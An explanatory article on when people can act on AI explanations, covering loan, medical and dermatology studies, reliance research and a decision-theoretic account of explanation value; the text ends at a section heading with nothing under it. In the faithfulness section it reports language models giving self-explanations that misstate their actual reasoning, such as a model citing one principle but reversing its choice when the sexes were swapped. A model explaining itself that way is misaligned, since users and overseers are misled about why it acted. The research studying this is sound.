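# Actionable AI explanations: when people can act on a model's recommendation, and how value conflicts stop them

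## AI recommendations, their explanations and the people who receive them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data and have no such rules to list, so even their designers may be unable to say why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce an explanation as a separate step. Some probe the system from outside, and others examine its internal workings. Users can also ask language models, which are systems that generate text, to explain their own outputs.

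Work on actionable explanations starts with the question of whether people can do anything useful with the reasons they are given for a recommendation. An explanation can be true and clear and still not give the reader anything to do. It can also point to a step that the reader could take but refuses to, because it conflicts with something they value.

### Predictions, recommendations and decisions

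The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which help companies apply the European Union's AI Act, distinguish between predictions, recommendations and decisions, terms that overlap in ordinary speech. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones, such as a 30 per cent chance that a borrower will fail to repay. A recommendation suggests a specific action, such as refusing the loan. A decision takes effect without human intervention, as when the system refuses the loan and sends the letter. The Commission adds that a recommendation becomes a decision if it is applied automatically.

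The same model can be used to produce a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, somebody at the lender has to decide how much risk is too much, and a charity that lends to poor households may set that limit differently from a commercial bank. Explaining the prediction does not explain the limit, so an applicant could accept the explanation and still dispute the limit. A recommendation becomes a decision when nobody exercises judgment before it takes effect. This can happen without any change to the software, if a loan officer gets into the habit of signing whatever appears on the screen.

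The Commission lists generated content, such as text, as another kind of output. When someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad, the answer is generated content that also works as a recommendation. In the broad sense, an AI recommendation is any output that proposes or implies a course of action, such as a dose, a refusal or a piece of advice.

### Five explanations of one refused loan

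*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) describes Evan, who applies for a loan of $12,500 over 60 months at 17.5 per cent interest. He has worked for five years, earns $30,000 and has a credit rating of E on a scale from A to F. A model that the researchers trained on past loans rejects his application. By trying other values, they found that the model would have accepted it if he earned more than $42,000 and everything else stayed the same. That threshold and the table's suggestions about work come from the study; the other lines in the table are illustrations.

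| Kind of explanation | What it contains | What Evan might read |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input counted for or against | Your income counted most against you, then your credit rating. |
| Similar cases | Earlier cases like this one, with their outcomes | Of ten past borrowers with your salary and rating, four stopped paying. |
| Counterfactual explanation | How the input would have had to differ for another output | With an income above $42,000 you would have got the loan. |
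| Directive explanation | Specific steps towards another output | To get above $42,000, look for a promotion or a second job. |
| Written rationale from a language model | Reasons in prose | Your salary leaves little room for repayments, and your rating suggests trouble with earlier debts. |

The two dominant feature attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one on cases close to Evan's, and reports the simple model's weights. SHAP calculates how much adding income changes the score, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. A counterfactual method searches for a small change to the application that would flip the result. Singh and colleagues compare a counterfactual to a planning problem that specifies only the present state and the goal. A directive explanation adds the steps between them.

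The written rationale is different because a language model generates it in the same way as any other text. The model may be explaining its own answer, which researchers call a self-explanation, or putting another method's numbers into readable prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, see value in the second use for readers without technical training, but warn that the prose can over-interpret the numbers, leave things out or include invented causes. The remark about Evan's earlier debts is an example of this risk. It sounds reasonable, but the scoring model may never have had any information about why his rating is low.

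### Four recipients

An explanation's possible uses depend on who receives it. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) defines decision-makers as people who make decisions alongside an AI system, and decision subjects as the people those decisions directly affect. Evan's loan officer, a decision-maker, can follow the recommendation, override it, ask Evan for more documents or pass the case to a colleague. Some decision-makers have a legal obligation to work in the decision subject's interest, but this obligation is weaker for someone who processes loan applications. Evan, the decision subject, can try to change his circumstances and apply again, challenge the refusal, or go to another lender.

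Developers want explanations for other purposes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, choosing input features and improving training data among them. If an attribution showed that the model relied heavily on postcodes, a developer could remove postcodes from the inputs, but Evan could only respond by moving house.

The fourth recipient is the advice-seeker, who has no obvious place in the standard lists. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts people into developers, validators, operators and subjects, which suits a bank or a hospital. But someone who asks a chatbot about their own life is both operator and subject, with no institution on the other side. If Evan asks whether he should borrow at 17.5 per cent at all, he can take all or part of the advice, ask what it assumes about his spending, or end the conversation. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that people seek medical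 and financial advice, but focuses on the danger that they follow it too readily.

The same person also needs different explanations at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor with a new risk-assessment tool, who wants an overview of the system while learning to use it and later wants to know the reasons behind one patient's score.

### Faithfulness and understandability

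An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output. It is understandable if the person it is meant for understands it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats these as separate requirements, which it calls "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful". It also distinguishes both from whether the output was correct. For example, a lender's system can wrongly refuse a good borrower even when the explanation faithfully reflects how it reached that decision.

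The two requirements can conflict. A full description of a model's workings may be faithful but useless to Evan, while a single sentence he can follow will leave out a good deal. If he is going to act on that sentence, what it does include needs to be true of the model. If it gives his income as the reason for the refusal when the model's decision actually depended on his rating, he could spend two years getting to $42,000 and be refused again. For this reason, Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how well it matches human reasoning, and language models are very good at producing plausible explanations.

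How would anyone know whether a self-explanation is faithful? Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar cases. In their test an observer sees a model's answer about, for instance, one patient's risk of heart disease, and then guesses its answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

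gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers guess right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 0.3. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 generation, including open ones, the gain ran from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations carried information about the models. But 5 to 15 per cent of them misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

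The observers in this experiment were language models, so it measured the information in the text but not what a human reader would get out of it. Researchers also disagree about testing methods. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that alter the input and watch the output, because a language model may change its answer between runs or when a comma is missing. Mayne and colleagues partly address this objection by comparing real records that differ in at most two features, but they take only one answer per case, so chance variation remains.

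Larger models seem to be better, up to a point, at identifying changes to an input that would flip their own predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed such changes, and the predictions flipped 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar increase within one family of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones.

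### Reliance and its two failures

Reliance means acting on an AI output. It is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, show why the two need separate measures: a loan officer may distrust the system and still have to use it. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong output. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one. If Evan would have repaid and the officer goes along with the refusal, she over-relies. If he would have defaulted and she approves him anyway, she under-relies. (A real lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Experimenters can get round this with old loans whose outcome is on file.)

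Agreement with the system is poor evidence of reliance, because the officer might have refused Evan even without the recommendation. Most researchers therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a version of this sequence. It lets researchers count the cases that matter most, in which a person abandons a wrong decision for correct advice or keeps a right decision despite bad advice.

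All of these measures require correct answers to compare decisions against. Such answers exist for loan defaults and many diagnoses, but whether Evan should move back in with his parents to save money has no correct answer, or at least none that leaves out what Evan cares about. The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are therefore much less meaningful for his decision.

### The assumption that explanations let people act

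In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) described an assumption behind much of the field, that explanations enable people to act by changing what they know. They reviewed surveys of the field and matched ten categories of information in explanations to the actions that might follow. Many of these actions were mental, such as understanding the model better or deciding whether to keep using it. They also identified six distinct kinds of action outside the system, such as contacting another person for help.

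Few researchers have tested AI explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent, included a test of an explanation on people. The figure is probably too low, because the search relied on words in titles and abstracts, and an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. By either count, most methods were not tested on people, and in some of the tests researchers only asked people whether they found the explanation explainable.

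People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them decide well. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to start drawing a US Social Security pension. After each try, one group got informative explanations, one got explanations that contained nothing new, and one got none. On a later test without help, the informed group made smaller errors than the group with empty explanations and earned larger bonuses than either of the others. Yet people rated the empty explanations as just as satisfying as the informative ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 participants approved or refused loan requests. They considered counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other kinds, but decided more accurately with them.

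Studies that measured people's decisions have found mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) than without them (40.0 per cent), and the paper reports no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw a prediction first and its explanation afterwards. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed at about 34 per cent when the prediction was wrong and slipped from 65 to 62 per cent when it was right, a difference too small to mean much.

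In an exploratory analysis in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the explanation that made the system's mistakes most obvious reduced over-reliance to zero, while written explanations reduced it much less. This likely means that explanations help when they make errors easy to spot, which many do not.

These experiments test the first half of the assumption, from explanation to knowledge and judgement. The second half, from knowledge to action, has had less attention. Participants in the loan and pension experiments worked on cases that were not their own, so they did not have to act on what they learned. *Position* (2026) points out that explanations can simply frustrate people who have no control over the outcome. Control may not be enough either. Evan could understand and believe the $42,000 threshold, be offered evening work that would let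 him reach it, and still decline because he spends his evenings looking after his father.

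## What makes an explanation actionable

Researchers use "actionable" in several senses, and Evan's $42,000 threshold is actionable in only some of them. In the loosest sense, the word means little more than informative. Shymanski and colleagues used it this way in their pension experiment, to distinguish explanations with real content from empty ones. Stricter definitions also cover what the recipient does next, but they differ on whether a change of mind is enough and whether the action has to alter the AI's output.

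### Definitions for users, applicants and developers

Mansi and Riedl define actionable explanations broadly, as those whose information enables practical action. The action can be mental, external (outside the system) or an interaction with the system, such as clicking a button to request more information. They acknowledge that most researchers would not count a mental change as an action, but they include it because it can influence the other two kinds, as when a user decides to stop relying on a system.

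Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), several of whom also described Evan's case, give a narrower definition in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*. They call an explanation of a decision actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. This suits algorithmic recourse, the search for changes that would reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Evan's threshold meets this definition because he can work out from it that he needs to earn more. But the definition leaves out other sensible actions. If the explanation persuades him that he cannot afford to borrow at 17.5 per cent and he drops the plan, it has helped him even though the refusal stands. The definition also fits his loan officer badly, since she wants to know whether to follow the recommendation and doesn't need to change it.

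*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes another standard for people who build and study models. Interpretability research explains or analyses how AI models work. The paper defines this research as actionable if its findings guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. It defines an action as a decision that a person makes in response to a finding and would not have made otherwise.

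Orgad and colleagues then grade research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers spell out an action, and validation is how much evidence they have that it works. Suppose a developer at Evan's lender discovers that the model relies heavily on postcodes. Saying that this "could make lending fairer" scores low on both scales. Instructions for removing postcodes and retraining the model are concrete, but they score high on validation only after the developer has followed them and checked that the model refuses fewer good borrowers without making more mistakes elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues cite a robot-learning project whose researchers estimated which training demonstrations did harm, and matched or beat the best existing results with only 33 per cent of the original data.

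Validation should include a comparison with simpler methods. In one benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, prompting and further training often steered language models better than methods based on interpretability. In such a case, a developer could act on the interpretability finding but would have little reason to. Some researchers object to the whole standard because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues partly agree. A 2021 analysis they cite described certain layers of a language model as a memory and recommended no particular action, but later researchers built on it to edit what models had learned. Orgad and colleagues want the field to track usefulness without demanding it of every paper.

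*Position* adds that whoever offers an explanation, to any kind of recipient, should specify what it allows people to modify, who may modify it, and under what constraints. For example, a developer may want to change a model's training data, while a domain expert may want to impose a safety rule on the same model but have no authority to retrain it. An explanation that traces an error to bad training data helps the expert only if there is someone to report it to. This difficulty is common in practice. In *Position*'s survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 38.2 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows.

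The position paper mainly covers changes to the AI system, but its questions are just as useful for Evan. He can change only his application and his circumstances, not the lender's model, and his job, his father and his limited time restrict what he can do.

### What doctors and teachers said they would do

These definitions come mostly from researchers' own reasoning about what people need. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers what they needed. The doctors ranged from first-year residents to clinicians with more than 30 years' experience. The teachers taught computer science in middle or high schools and had 7 to 30 years' experience.

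The interviews took place online and lasted 72 minutes on average. Each doctor imagined being the attending physician at a large hospital, using an AI system to decide on drug doses for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. Each teacher imagined using an AI system to place students in computer science courses of different levels, with help from other school staff. The interviewers then showed participants a picture of an interface for their task and asked them to think aloud about how they would use it. The doctors' interface looked like an electronic health record. The pictures were not interactive, so participants described what they expected each part to do.

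From the transcripts, Mansi and colleagues drew up 12 categories of information that participants wanted and matched them to the actions that participants described.

| Information wanted | Example | An action it supported |
|---|---|---|
| User variables | This patient's glucose is out of range, so these drugs apply | Compare the output with other knowledge |
| Alternative outcomes | How different test scores would change a student's placement | Change a decision |
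| Model specification | The name of the algorithm and its accuracy | Judge the model's performance |
| Creators' assumptions | How the designers expected doctors to work | Decide whether to use the system |
| Data sourcing and use | Whether the data came from one hospital or the whole country | Set expectations about an outcome |
| Cross references | Practice guidelines or state teaching standards | Check the system's information |
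| Qualifications | Whether an endocrinologist or a pharmacist helped to build it | Check the system's information |
| Other users' experiences | Why a colleague rejected the same recommendation | Understand other people's choices |
| Relationships with other users | Who else is making decisions about this patient | Share a decision and the reasons for it |
| Pathways for system support | How quickly someone will respond to a reported error | Ask for help |
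| Consequences for the user | What may happen to the doctor or teacher | Prevent harm |
| Consequences for other stakeholders | What a drug will cost the patient | Talk to the people affected |

Standard explanation methods such as feature attribution and counterfactual explanations cover only about the first two rows. Participants most often asked for cross references, which come from outside the model. They also wanted to know a lot about other people. One doctor said that a rejection by a pain specialist would carry different weight from one by a third-year resident. Information about how to get support led to the most external actions, but only if the support would come in time. A teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system, and a doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes.

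The catalogue has 60 actions: 30 mental, 13 with the system and 17 external. Across the interviews, Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mentions of mental actions (82 per cent of the total), 200 of actions with the system and 270 of external actions. The mental share depends partly on how finely the researchers divided mental actions. They list understanding the model's algorithm, the data used to build the system and the data that influenced the output as separate actions, and one remark could count towards several of these. The boundaries between categories are also loose. One external action is to change one's own "mental or physical state", which the researchers admit is broad.

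Participants described all 60 actions, but nobody in the study prescribed a dose or placed a student. A doctor who talks about phoning the pharmacist in an interview may not do it during a night shift. Mansi and colleagues call their findings formative and note that the results depend on the scenarios. The catalogue is good evidence of what professionals think they need, and a useful list of behaviours for other researchers to look for in a working hospital or school.

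### Whether trusting a system more is an action

One doctor had trouble saying what they would do with information about the model's variables. "I think I would trust the application more," the doctor said, and admitted that this was "not an active verb". Mansi and colleagues still count greater trust as an action. Their catalogue of actions includes having feelings about the system, such as trust and confidence.

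If feeling more trust counts as an action, it is hard to think of an explanation that isn't actionable. The empty explanations in the pension experiment would presumably qualify, because they left people as satisfied as the informative ones did. The researchers also treat frustration as a mental action, and two of the doctors described getting frustrated with incorrect justifications, so an explanation that only annoyed its reader would qualify too. A designer could meet this standard with a reassuring sentence that had nothing to do with the model.

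Some mental actions should still count when judging whether an explanation is actionable. Another doctor said that information about the variables would help in thinking of alternative treatments if a patient had already reacted badly to gabapentin. That thinking is a mental action, but it could change the prescription. The researchers also classify changing a decision as a mental action, and an explanation can be useful even if all it does is change somebody's decision.

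Orgad and colleagues define an action as something a person would not otherwise have decided, which offers a way to separate these cases. If the doctor who trusts the system more now stops checking its doses by hand, the explanation has changed what the doctor does. But if the doctor still checks every dose and prescribes as before, it has changed only how the doctor feels.

This test needs one adjustment, for explanations that confirm a plan. Suppose an explanation shows a doctor that the system took the patient's kidney function into account, and she prescribes the dose she already had in mind. The explanation did not change her decision, but she would have lowered the dose if it had shown that the system ignored kidney function. A better test is whether anything the explanation could have revealed would have changed her decision. This is close to the idea behind the value of information,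 which is the gain in expected utility that an ideal decision-maker gets from a piece of information.

With that adjustment, some explanations fail the test. *Position* gives the example of an image that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found on a mammogram. The image may add nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. But an explanation that passes the test is not necessarily good. If the system's doses are sometimes wrong, the doctor who stopped checking them has acted on the explanation and put patients at risk.

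### A questionnaire for measuring actionability

Singh and colleagues wanted a measure that would not depend on researchers' intuitions about which explanations people can act on. They collected 22 questions from five existing instruments, including one for rating patient leaflets and one for rating security advice on the web. They then reduced the questions to seven statements about the information a person has received.

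To test the questionnaire, the researchers recruited 165 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks and divided them into two groups of nearly equal size. In each group, some people saw decisions about loans and imagined being the applicant, while others saw predictions about whether an employee would resign and imagined being the employee's supervisor. Participants saw counterfactual explanations, directive explanations and prototype explanations, which present a typical case from the data.

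The first group saw two explanations at a time and chose the one they considered more actionable. The researchers left the word undefined to avoid steering people towards their own definition. In both settings, people preferred directive explanations to counterfactual ones, and counterfactual ones to prototypes. The second group rated single explanations on the seven statements, and rated directive explanations only slightly higher than counterfactual ones.

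| The information... | Directive rated above counterfactual? | Directive rated above prototype? |
|---|---|---|
| is clear and easy to understand | No | Yes |
| helps me understand the reasons for the decision | Loans only | Yes |
| is relevant to my circumstances | No | Loans only |
| is socially appropriate | No | Loans only |
| lets me correct misunderstandings about my situation | No | Yes |
| lets me identify a feasible action | No | Yes |
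| lets me break an action into steps | Yes | Yes |

("No" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With about 40 people in each setting, they could have missed a small one.)

The result for feasible actions is the most informative, because that statement is the closest to Singh and colleagues' definition of actionability. They had expected directive explanations to do better on it, but this did not happen. One participant suggested this was because most people already know how they might improve a credit score, even if a counterfactual does not list any actions. Someone who reads that an income above $42,000 would have been enough does not need to be told that a promotion could raise their income. Listing the steps may matter more when people are less familiar with how to reach the goal.

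The settings also affected the ratings. Supervisors rated directive explanations as no more relevant to their own circumstances than prototypes, probably because the explanations concerned somebody else's job. One of the fictional employees, Tanya, was working overtime, travelling more for work and very dissatisfied with her relationships with colleagues. A supervisor might be able to reduce her overtime and travel, but has little control over how she feels about her colleagues.

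The questionnaire measures perceived actionability. Participants were not applying for loans and could not carry out the steps, and Singh and colleagues leave it to later work to test how well the ratings match what people can actually do. The questionnaire can also miss a conflict with a person's values. Some of the instruments it draws on, which doctors and patients use to make decisions together, ask whether an option fits the patient's values. Singh and colleagues turned this into the statement about being socially appropriate. Evan could agree that it is appropriate to suggest a second job and still be unwilling to leave his father alone in the evenings.

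### A better diagnosis without a better next step

A large trial on skin conditions suggests that people do not always know what to do once an AI system has helped them to the right answer. *Consumer Understanding of Skin Concerns With an AI-Powered Informational Tool*, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in April 2026, reports the trial, which tested how well members of the public could use an AI system to research a skin problem. Sayres and Liu (2026), who helped to run the trial at Google, summarise it in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*.

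*An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a study of 2,345 people who had looked for information about a skin problem in the previous year. Participants saw photographs and medical histories from 127 real cases and imagined that each case was their own. One group researched the cases with web searches and other familiar tools. Another used a prototype that displayed three to seven conditions predicted by an AI model, with textbook images and details of symptoms and treatments. A third group used the same interface, but a panel of dermatologists supplied the conditions, to imitate an AI system that always agreed with the experts.

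| | Familiar tools | AI predictions | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the condition correctly | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Chose the right next step | 60% | No significant improvement | About 63% |

*AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (Practical Dermatology, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of people with AI predictions named a condition, compared with 41 per cent of those with familiar tools. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore came from a greater willingness to guess. But accuracy among those who named a condition was also higher with AI predictions, at about 37 per cent compared with about 19 per cent.

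Choosing a next step meant deciding, for instance, between a home remedy and an urgent visit to a clinic. The AI predictions did not significantly improve these choices. People who used them were slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have (30 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent with familiar tools). The dermatologists' list more than quadrupled the share of correct names but raised the share of correct next steps by only about three percentage points, so a more accurate model would probably not have helped much.

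Sayres and Liu think the problem may be that the information was too general. They designed the prototype to match images to conditions and let the user decide what to do. Dermatologists had written the text about each condition, but it did not address how severe the user's own case was. Someone who learns that a rash is probably eczema may still not know whether it needs a doctor this week.

The participants were judging other people's skin, so the trial could not show what they would have done about their own. In an earlier study by the same research programme, 110 people with current skin problems used a similar app and then saw a clinician. They could open the app during the consultation, and the clinicians used it as a shared reference point and found it helpful 92 per cent of the time. Showing an explanation to a doctor is also a way of acting on it, but the trial's score for next steps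 would not have captured this.

### Four conditions for being able to act

None of these papers puts the following four conditions together. They are a synthesis of the definitions and findings above, and a working list that later evidence may change. An explanation is actionable for a particular recipient if:

1. it identifies an option, or gives the recipient enough to work one out;
2. the option is within the recipient's power and authority;
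3. the option would have the effect that the explanation leads the recipient to expect;
4. the recipient can accept the option, given what they value.

The options can include actions that don't change the AI's output, such as rejecting a recommendation, getting a second opinion or giving up on a loan. The skin prototype often failed to meet the first condition because people who knew the name of a skin problem still could not tell what to do about it. The second condition follows from the position paper's questions about who may modify what. A hospital doctor may be able to reject a dose but not correct the model that keeps recommending it, so the same explanation can be actionable for one purpose but not another.

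The third condition makes the list stricter than the questionnaire, where a false explanation can still get high ratings. An unfaithful explanation that led Evan to pursue a higher income for nothing would fail this condition, even though he had an option and the power to take it. The conditions cover whether a person can act on an explanation, not whether doing so is wise. Evan might get the loan by working evenings, then be unable to keep up the repayments once the second job ends.

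The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. One could object that Evan is able to take evening work and chooses not to, so the explanation was actionable. Singh and colleagues' definition supports this view. The view also has a practical advantage, because designers can check whether an option exists without knowing anything about Evan's family. If unacceptable options counted as failures of the explanation, a person could make any explanation a bad one by disliking its recommendation.

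But an explanation is supposed to serve the recipient's purpose, and Evan's purpose was never to get a loan by any means possible. If every option it gives him would mean neglecting his father, he is no better able to act than before he read it. Treating acceptability as a separate condition keeps the distinction behind the objection, because we can then say both that Evan could take the job and that he could not accept it. It also suggests a different remedy. More detail about how to find evening work would not help him, but if the model would have approved a smaller loan at his present salary, an explanation that included this might give him an option he was willing to take.

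## When an explanation can improve a decision

An explanation that only confirms a doctor's plan can still be useful, because it could have changed her mind. Statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results depend on something unknown, provides a way to calculate how useful it is. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) apply the theory to AI explanations. They argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves results in a well-defined task, and that anyone who proposes a new kind of explanation should specify the task first.

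### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues define a task by what a person can do, what they don't know, how good each result would be and what information they have. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy.

| Part | Meaning | In the biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The options open to the decision-maker | Biopsy or no biopsy |
| States | The ways the world might be | The patient has the disease or does not |
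| Utility | A score for each combination of action and state | 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that does not, *e* for no biopsy |
| Signal | The information available before the choice | A chest X-ray, a model's risk score and an explanation of the score |

They also need a probability distribution covering how common the disease is and how often each signal appears in patients with and without it.

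The next step is to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do. This person knows the whole distribution and always picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Without the signal, they have to treat every patient alike, and Hullman and colleagues call their expected score the rational baseline. With the signal, they use Bayes' rule to update each patient's probability of disease before choosing, and their expected score is the rational benchmark.

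baseline = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

benchmark = average over *v* of ( max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) given *v*] )

value of information = benchmark − baseline

Here *a* is the action, *s* the state, *u* the utility and *v* the signal. Nobody with the same signal can beat the benchmark on average, but many people will fall short of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information similarly, as the expected loss that a signal could prevent if someone used it optimally. It also notes that people may misinterpret an AI system's output or give it too much or too little weight.

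### What the same risk score is worth to different patients

Suppose that 30 per cent of patients have the disease. The signal raises the probability of disease to 90 per cent for a quarter of all patients and lowers it to 10 per cent for the rest, so the average is still 30 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, but the utilities come from the paper.

If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. Skipping the biopsy has a utility of *e*. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy when *p* is greater than *e*, so *e* is the probability of disease above which this patient would want the procedure. It is high for someone who dreads surgery and low for someone who cannot bear uncertainty.

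For a patient with *e* = 0.5, a biopsy without the signal has an expected utility of 0.3, so doing nothing is better, with a utility of 0.5. With the signal, the doctor orders a biopsy in the high-risk quarter of cases and does nothing in the rest. The expected utility is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the signal is worth 0.1.

| *e* | Best plan without the signal | Score | Best plan with the signal | Score | Value of the signal |
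|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Biopsy | 0.30 | Biopsy at either risk | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Either | 0.30 | Biopsy only at high risk | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | No biopsy | 0.50 | Biopsy only at high risk | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | No biopsy | 0.70 | Biopsy only at high risk | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | No biopsy | 0.95 | No biopsy at either risk | 0.95 | 0 |

The signal is most valuable to a patient who could have chosen either way. It has no value when *e* is 0.95, because even a 90 per cent chance of disease is not enough for that patient to act, or when *e* is 0.05, because a 10 per cent chance is already enough. Given their values, these patients would make the same choice whatever the result. Even if they understand and believe the risk score, a clearer explanation of it would give them no reason to choose differently. Evan is in a similar position if he would turn down evening work whatever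 the exact income threshold.

The example simplifies by giving the same utility, *e*, to skipping the biopsy whether or not the patient is ill, although leaving a disease undetected is surely worse than sparing a healthy person a procedure. The result also depends heavily on the utilities. An earlier version of the paper assigned 0 to a biopsy that finds disease, −100 to one that does not and −10 to skipping the biopsy. With those numbers, a biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 90 per cent, and the signal in the table would have no value.

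Hullman and colleagues also made an estimate from hospital records that included chest X-rays. With *e* at 0.5, the information about a patient was worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. That leaves a fair amount of room for improvement, but the decision was hypothetical. The researchers treated patients as having heart disease if certain blood test results passed the cut-off for their age. They also had to group similar X-rays, because every X-ray is unique and an ideal decision-maker who had memorised which image went with which result would seem to know every diagnosis. The 0.12 figure therefore depends partly on the grouping, and a doctor looking at the original images could in principle notice something the grouping had hidden.

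### Why an ideal decision-maker learns nothing from most explanations

The signal in the biopsy example consists of the input *x* (the X-ray), the prediction *ŷ* (the risk score) and the explanation *z*. Methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate the explanation from *x* and *ŷ* alone. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, adding such an explanation to the input and the prediction does not improve an ideal decision-maker's expected score.

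1. The method is a fixed procedure, so anyone who knows *x*, *ŷ* and the procedure can work out *z*.
2. Given *x* and *ŷ*, the same *z* would therefore appear whether the patient was ill or healthy.
3. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely in every state leaves the probabilities as they were. The probability of disease given *x*, *ŷ* and *z* is the same as the probability given *x* and *ŷ*.
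4. If the probabilities are the same, so is the best action for each patient, and so is the average score.

Hullman and colleagues prove this with a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. A signal that is a function of another, which they call a "garbling" of the original, cannot be more useful than the original in any decision problem. The prediction is also a garbling of the input, so an ideal decision-maker who had the X-ray would not need the risk score either.

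Under Proposition 1, the task sets the upper limit on performance, and that limit stays the same whichever explanation method someone uses, as Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. Designers who replace a feature attribution with a counterfactual explanation may help people get closer to the limit, but they cannot raise it.

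The proposition does not cover information from other sources. The doctors Mansi and colleagues interviewed wanted to know why a colleague had rejected the same recommendation and what a drug would cost the patient. Nobody could calculate either from an X-ray and a risk score, so even an ideal decision-maker might learn something from the answers, which is a good reason to take such requests seriously.

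### How an explanation can still help a person

Real doctors cannot turn an X-ray into an exact probability, and Hullman and colleagues describe two ways an explanation might make up for this. First, it might help people who perceive the information in the input imprecisely. They may estimate the probability of disease better if relating the explanation to the disease takes less effort than relating the whole image to it. Second, it could help people who have the right probabilities but sometimes choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time, to judge whether to follow the model. For example, a radiologist who sees that a high risk score is based on the size of the heart can compare this with what she knows about heart disease.

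This kind of checking requires some prior knowledge. A person who doesn't know how the features relate to the disease, or how often the model is right, can't judge either the prediction or its explanation. They would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. The same list of important features could therefore help the radiologist but not her patient.

Evan also lacks information that an ideal decision-maker would have. He does not know how the lender's model treats every possible application, so the $42,000 threshold is new information to him.

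Wording can also remove information. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) applies the same benchmark and baseline to how an AI system words its information. If a system described both groups of biopsy patients as at "some risk", the doctor couldn't tell them apart, and the message would be worth nothing instead of a possible 0.1.

### Potential value and actual effect

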